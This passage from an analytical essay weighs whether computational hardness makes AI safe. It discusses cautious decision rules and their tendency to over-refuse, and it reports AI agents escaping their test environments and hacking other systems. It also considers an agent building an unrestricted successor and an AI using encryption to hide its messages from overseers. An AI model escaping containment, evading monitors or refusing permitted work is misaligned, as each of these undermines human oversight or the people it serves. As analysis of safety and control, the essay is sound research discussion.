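$$P(h_n\mid e)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big[P(h_1\mid e)+\dots+P(h_n\mid e)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between zero and one. The system refuses an action if any hypothesis on this list puts the probability of harm above a fixed limit.

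Suppose there are five hypotheses about a proposed action, and the limit is 5 per cent:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | On the list if $\alpha$ = 0.2 | On the list if $\alpha$ = 0.05 | On the list if $\alpha$ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2% | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5% | no | no | yes |
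| 5 | 0.01 | 90% | no | no | yes |

The average probability of harm is about 4 per cent, so a system that used the average would act. With $\alpha=0.05$, the list includes the third hypothesis, so the system refuses to act. With $\alpha=0.2$, the highest estimate on the list is 0.2 per cent, so the system acts.

For any small failure probability $\delta$, if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis stays on the list for ever. In that case, no action the system allows has a true probability of harm above the limit. This works because evidence seldom counts heavily against the hypothesis that generated it. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100. This means that, with at least 99 per cent probability,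 the posterior never falls below a hundredth of the prior. The sum in brackets never exceeds one, so a hypothesis whose posterior stays above $\alpha$ always passes the test.

The guarantee holds even when observations aren't independent, but only if the true hypothesis has a positive prior. It therefore doesn't cover a system that has left the true hypothesis out.

It can also take an enormous amount of computation. If the true hypothesis has a prior of $2^{-100}$ and $\delta$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ must be below about $8\times10^{-33}$. Even if the leading hypothesis has half of the posterior probability, the list may contain nearly $10^{32}$ others. This is the long list from premise 2, and here a system has a reason to go through it. If earlier evidence has already raised the probability of the true hypothesis to 10 per cent, and the system treats that as its new prior, $\alpha$ can be almost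 0.001 and the list has fewer than 700 members. Bengio and colleagues warn that even approximating the list is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to find plausible but alarming hypotheses, but leave open how to correct for the network's errors.

### Caution about anything new

The rule requires a description of harm, or data from which to learn one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) offers a guarantee that needs neither. Its agent collects the most probable hypotheses until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human operator, decide instead.

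The agent may have no evidence about what follows an action it has never taken, such as disabling its off switch. One hypothesis matches the true one except that all rewards drop to zero for ever once the agent disables the switch. It is only a little longer than the true hypothesis and fits the evidence equally well until the agent does so, which means the agent can't rule it out. If $\beta$ is high enough, this hypothesis stays in the set and disabling the switch looks worthless, so the agent chooses something else or defers to its mentor. Near-ties between hypotheses therefore make this agent careful, rather than paralysing it as the objector expects.

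Let $w$ be the prior of the truth and $c$ the ratio of the twin's prior to it. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, by an action the mentor did not choose, is at most $(1-\beta)/(cw)$. If $w$ is 0.1 and describing the event takes 20 extra bits, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a $\beta$ of about 0.999999999. The guarantee covers every event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, whether or not the designers thought of it. In the long run the agent also performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. But Cohen and Hutter concede that the agent is tractable only with a very simple set of hypotheses.

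Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result without looking for the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers hypotheses in which a reward can be $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If $L$ is a million, it does this once it sees about a two-in-a-million chance that every future reward will be $-L$.

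If a program of $K$ bits can recognise an event, the agent will never be the first to cause it as long as $L$ is at least $2^{K}$ times a constant. Each extra bit in the description of a disaster therefore doubles the $L$ that the designers need. The upper limit on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety also grows in proportion to $L$, so protection against complicated disasters may require a great many interruptions. This agent isn't computable either. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

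### Refusing too much

A twin hypothesis exists for unprecedented good events, such as curing malaria, as well as for bad ones, such as disabling the off switch. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve anything that requires more ability than its mentors have. More adventurous mentors would help, but only if someone can establish that they are safe.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a small game. Each of ten actions had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of features it shared with a hidden list. There were 1,024 possible lists. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games, a very low $\alpha$ made the system refuse almost everything, so it rarely caused explosions and earned little reward. An $\alpha$ close to one allowed nearly everything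 and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the rule did about as well as simply averaging the hypotheses, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, so its guarantee brought little practical benefit in this game.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide in every case whether a language model's output breaks a policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem doesn't show how often a filter would block permissible outputs in ordinary use.

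Refusing to act can itself do harm. If a plane is on fire and every possible landing has a 20 per cent chance of killing the passengers, a system that limits this risk to 5 per cent won't land it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose comparing the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withholding it only if answering is worse by a set margin. This rule would allow the plane to land. But their safety argument is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. Their argument also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

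A system that refuses nearly everything does little harm by itself, but its operators will be tempted to raise $\alpha$ until the system becomes useful. Raising $\alpha$ removes the least probable hypotheses first, and one of those may be the only one that predicts the harm. In the example with five hypotheses, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 drops the one that predicts a 30 per cent chance of harm, so the system goes ahead.

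## Whether an agent must reason optimally to be dangerous

The system that raised the pressure in the tank was dangerous because it neglected one hypothesis but was otherwise competent enough to run a chemical plant. Under Premise 5, that combination can't occur on a scale that would matter to the world, because a machine that thinks slowly or skips hypotheses is not capable enough to be dangerous.

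An agent does not have to reason optimally to be dangerous, since people also skip nearly every hypothesis and can still be dangerous. A weaker version of the objection is that hard problems may hold every limited reasoner to roughly the level people have already reached, so that a machine could never get far ahead of the people who would have to stop it. Several writers who doubt the more alarming forecasts about AI have argued for something like this.

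### Steep problems

Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, compares designing minds to simulating molecules. Chemists began simulating molecules on computers in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then, but the simulations are still hard because the work grows so steeply with the size of the problem. Naam suspects that the same is true of designing minds, and that a mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard to build.

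One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, turned the idea into a spreadsheet. It assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2, which then designs its own successor, and so on. Suppose that a designer's capacity for work is proportional to its intelligence, and that the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. Each generation's intelligence is then

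$$I_{k+1}=2\sqrt{I_k},$$

which gives 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, up to a limit of 4. If the difficulty grows exponentially instead, the rule becomes $I_{k+1}=2+\ln I_k$ and the limit is about 3.15. Naam concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

That follows from the assumptions, but it gives little support to premise 5. Naam compares the machine with the entire team that built it, so if the team counts as 1, growth stops at a machine three or four times as intelligent as a whole laboratory, though it is unclear what that would amount to. Naam acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out new hardware. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that a machine able to obtain more computing could keep improving, though each improvement would take more of it. The theory of an intelligence explosion also doesn't require endless growth, since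 a machine could escape its operators' control before it stopped improving.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about mathematics. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so Myhrvold infers that people who work at the boundary of hard problems needn't fear for their jobs, at least for now. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) cites a 1974 proof of this kind by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin, about statements in the elementary algebra of the real numbers. A program can always work out whether such a statement is provable, but for the hardest statements the time it needs grows exponentially with their length. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

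Such theorems are weak evidence about jobs, and Gwern finds a counterexample in Myhrvold's own text. Myhrvold names chess and Go as the most impressive things machines had done. Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP when the board can be any size, yet machines play it far better than anyone alive.

### From hard problems to small consequences

*Complexity no Bar to AI* supplies the missing steps in the argument that computational hardness makes AI harmless, and answers them. The table lists the steps that need an answer.

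| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks an agent faces are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact answers to the hardest cases |
| An agent can do such a task only when it is small | Approximate and specialised methods handle large ones |
| The best agent manages only slightly larger tasks than its rivals | Better hardware and code can multiply the size it manages |
| Doing a slightly larger task brings only slightly more reward | In a contest, a small lead can win the whole prize |
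| Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run | Small advantages compound |
| If each AI changes little, all AIs together change little | Developers can copy a program millions of times |

An agent can also change a task that it can't do. A driverless car may see worse than a person, but its designers can add laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor.

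The reply about hardware is weak because more computing helps little with some problems. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a million times as much computing lets an agent handle a problem a thousand times as large. But if the work doubles with every added unit, as the count of hypotheses does in premise 2, the same increase lets it handle a problem only twenty units larger. The sceptics are right about problems of this second kind, so an opponent has to argue that most of an agent's important problems are different, or that a small lead is enough to make the agent dangerous.

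An agent can often be dangerous without reasoning optimally, because its advantage over others can grow over a series of games or steps. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating that gave it an expected score of 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, it would lose about one game in 17 but only one five-game match in 500. Small differences in reliability at each step also add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes the plan about once in 21 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it about nine times in ten.

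Gwern also points to animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human being 86 billion. A cat has about eleven times as many as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, so extra neurons apparently bring diminishing returns. Yet people have driven many other species to extinction and reshaped the planet to suit themselves. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with one species having power over all the others. Neurons are a crude measure, since an elephant has three times as many as a person, and the comparison doesn't show that machines will make a similar advance over people.

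*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson on the general point. If P does not equal NP, every digital computer is limited, and the human brain might plausibly be limited too, but we can't infer from this how people and machines differ. Robots that wanted to defeat humanity would not have to solve every NP problem quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Aaronson adds that a proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

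This removes the theoretical support for premise 5 but doesn't show that the premise is false. Whether machines have better heuristics than people is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for chess, chemistry and politics.

### Walls made of hard problems

Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory when it started in 2013, thinks the whole debate uses the wrong concept. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, points out that no theorem in mathematics or computer science is about intelligence, and that nobody can calculate a bound on it or test a system for it. Adams thinks "superintelligence" has the same problem, so arguments about what a superintelligence could do are arguments about intuitions. Hardness has a definition and is a property of problems, so it doesn't depend on how clever the solver is.

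Adams draws two conclusions. First, machines face hard problems everywhere, just as people do, and nothing has unlimited powers of thought, even when it is only manipulating information. Discussions of AI risk often grant the machine such powers and ask only whether it could act in the physical world. Second, engineers who want to confine an AI should make escape require solving hard problems. Cryptographers already protect messages this way, since reading a well-encrypted message without the key requires solving a hard problem.

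Adams is right that no agent is all-powerful, so any argument for AI risk that assumes one fails. But most such arguments assume only an agent that outperforms people at some dangerous task, and a theorem about the hardest cases of a problem doesn't rule that out. Adams also admits to having no worked-out way to apply cryptography to AI safety. One obstacle is that a hard problem works as a barrier only if there is no way past it without solving the problem. An encrypted message meets that condition as long as the key is secret and the software has no faults. But a computer system that people use has to let data in and out, and an intruder needs to find only one mistake in it.

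Adams also asks anyone who proposes extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry or banning branches of research, to first produce a formal argument as rigorous as complexity theory. That seems too strict, since governments restrict work on dangerous pathogens without a theorem about how far an outbreak would spread. The same standard would also count against Adams, because no theorem shows that the problems an AI would have to solve to do harm are hard. Claims about hardness also rest partly on conjectures, one of which, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted six months after the essay appeared.

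### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem intended to show that nobody can create human-like intelligence by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. This formal argument is separate from their count of possible conversations, which Gyges criticises. If they are right, the objector could say that learning produces only poor imitations of people, and that these are no threat.

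Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect any number of examples of human behaviour, each a pair $(s,b)$ of a situation and what somebody did in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They even grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists.

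Let $n$ be the number of bits needed to describe a situation, $B$ the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

$$\Pr_s\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the score of a random guess, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. If five behaviours out of 100 would be human in each situation, guessing scores 5 per cent, and Ingenia might need only 6 per cent. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

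The theorem says that no tractable method achieves even this. The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of pairs $(x,y)$, where $y$ is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most $k$ bits predicts $y$ from $x$ every time, or no program of at most $k$ bits predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learning method would solve the puzzle:

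1. Give the method the puzzle's samples, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, and set $K=k$.
2. Test the program that it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

Suppose the method succeeds in one run out of ten, where success means finding a program that predicts correctly 55 per cent of the time. Fifty runs then have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one success. Testing each run's program on about 7,400 fresh samples is enough to distinguish it reliably from a coin toss, so the final answer is right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the second case, no program that short can do better than chance, so a program can pass the test only by luck. A fast learner would therefore make an intractable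 puzzle easy to solve, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner exists.

They conclude that existing AI systems, because companies built them in a limited time, must be "decoys" that behave unlike people in exponentially many situations, and that anybody who finds one human-like hasn't tested it hard enough. They also argue that building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a quick way to put the parts together would be a fast method for building the whole.

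### Human data and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the first step of the reduction. The puzzle's samples can come from almost any source that a fast program could imitate, while the samples in Ingenia's problem come from people. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from the puzzle's samples, and then the reduction fails. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed whatever the source of the data, and the appendix to the 2024 paper that presents the proof does require this. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns from examples, and computer scientists have known for decades that some patterns can't be learned in practice.

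If the argument showed that human behaviour was unlearnable, it would show the same of much easier things. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks have classified well since 2012. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would imply that neural networks can't learn to classify those photographs well. It would also imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

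The theorem's standard of success is also so low that a program can meet it without learning anything. Let the situation be an English text so far, in letters and spaces only, and let the behaviour be the next character the writer types. With 27 characters to choose from, a random guess is right less than 4 per cent of the time. A program that always guesses a space is right about one time in six, however long the text is. The formal definition used by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't exclude this task, though it is narrow, as they would no doubt point out.

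Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can be built to look for such structure, as some neural networks are for images. The fact that arbitrary data are unlearnable does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable. As Guerzhoy says, that inference is like calling a particular list of switches and conditions hard because the general problem is NP-hard.

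One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable, and some does exist. For example, a person can encrypt messages by hand with a secret list of random numbers, and no program that hasn't seen the list will learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy regards this example as unnatural, and a better one would have to matter for its own sake. The example also gives people no advantage over machines, since another person couldn't predict the messages either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

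In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest restate the result without answering this objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The published version is slightly more cautious and says that they cannot "realistically" do so reliably across all domains. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the theorem doesn't establish it either, for the same reason.

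Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it has produced creatures that talk. If no feasible physical process could do that, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This counts against the claim that making a human-level mind is intractable by any method. It has less force against a claim about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution worked through which animals survived. It still has some force there, since Ingenia was free to use any method.

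Even a sound version of the theorem would not support premise 5, because the theorem concerns how closely a machine resembles people. The best chess programs don't play like people, yet they beat the best human players. Similarly, a machine could behave differently from us in exponentially many situations and still be better than we are at breaking into computers.

### What present systems do

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if each line offered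 only two choices, there would be $2^{17{,}000{,}000}$ possible texts of that length, vastly more than the objector's $2^{100}$, and Claude found one that worked without going through the rest.

This is strong evidence against Myhrvold's expectation that machines would remain unable to do hard mathematics, and against any version of premise 5 under which an agent that skips hypotheses must be incompetent. It is only weak evidence that such an agent would be dangerous. By Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Mathematics also lets a solver check each step quickly and reliably, which is rarely possible elsewhere, and a failed proof does no damage and alerts nobody. An agent trying to seize a power grid would have neither advantage.

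OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers more ordinary work. Of the research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person between two and four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The results varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

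Agents that fail more than half the time are far from ideally rational, and the sceptics have a point that such agents will struggle with long plans. If a scheme needed ten such tasks in a row, and an agent had a 46 per cent chance at each, it would complete all ten about four times in 10,000. If it could tell when it had failed and make up to five independent attempts at each task, its chance of completing the scheme would rise to about 62 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. The danger from an unreliable agent therefore depends heavily on whether it can recognise its failures and whether anyone stops it after the first one.

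OpenAI's figures don't measure harm, since the tasks were legitimate research. The most direct evidence about harm comes from accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. A December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report mentions these disclosures and says that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies. These agents did, at least on a small scale, what premise 5 says such agents can't do. They reasoned imperfectly and considered only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses, but still got past barriers built to contain them.

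The incidents were not a catastrophe, however. Breaking into a computer is much easier than keeping control of it while its owners try to get it back, and the incidents don't show that an agent could keep control for long. It is also unclear what the agents were trying to achieve. An agent may leave its test environment because that is the quickest way to finish its task. It would still be an intruder, but it would pose a different problem from an agent whose goal was to escape. The incidents do refute the idea that computational limits guarantee safety.

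### Limits on every agent

There are some problems that no agent can solve, and a few of them matter to anyone planning something large. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people.

Measurement limits forecasts of a chaotic system as much as computation does, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would let a forecaster see about 20 days further ahead, and a million times more precisely about 40. Extra precision helps less with real weather, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. If wars and elections are at all like this, no agent can carry out a scheme that depends on exactly how people will react to each other years from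 now.

An agent that can correct its course often enough needs only short forecasts. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict how a bicycle will wobble ten seconds from now, but stays upright by correcting each wobble as it happens. The agent does have to remain able to make its corrections, which gives people opportunities to intervene.

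Strong encryption is a firmer limit. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ a second would need around 11 trillion years to try them all, and a machine a million times as fast would still need 11 million years. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible, but decades of searching have not produced one for the best ciphers.

Spies who want to read encrypted messages seldom attack the cipher itself. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant devices in them, tapped the cables between data centres, and exploited faults in common software before the public knew of them. It could also obtain keys by theft or by legal order. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. An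 AI could try many of the same methods, and it could use encryption itself. Encryption too hard for an AI to break would also stop people from reading the AI's messages, so the computational limits that Adams expects to confine an AI could also protect it.

The last of these limits, on finding the exactly best plan, restricts an agent least. As with the tours of Sweden and the world, improving a plan by the final fraction of a per cent can take far more computation than finding a good plan in the first place. An agent that settles for a good plan can solve very large problems. In 2012 the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen described a program that translates planning problems into conditions on a set of on-off switches. One test problem, about scheduling satellites, had nearly a million possible actions and became 70 million conditions on almost 20 million switches. The program found a plan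 without having to undo a single choice. This was not guaranteed, and a problem of the same size that an opponent had designed to be difficult could have kept the program running indefinitely.
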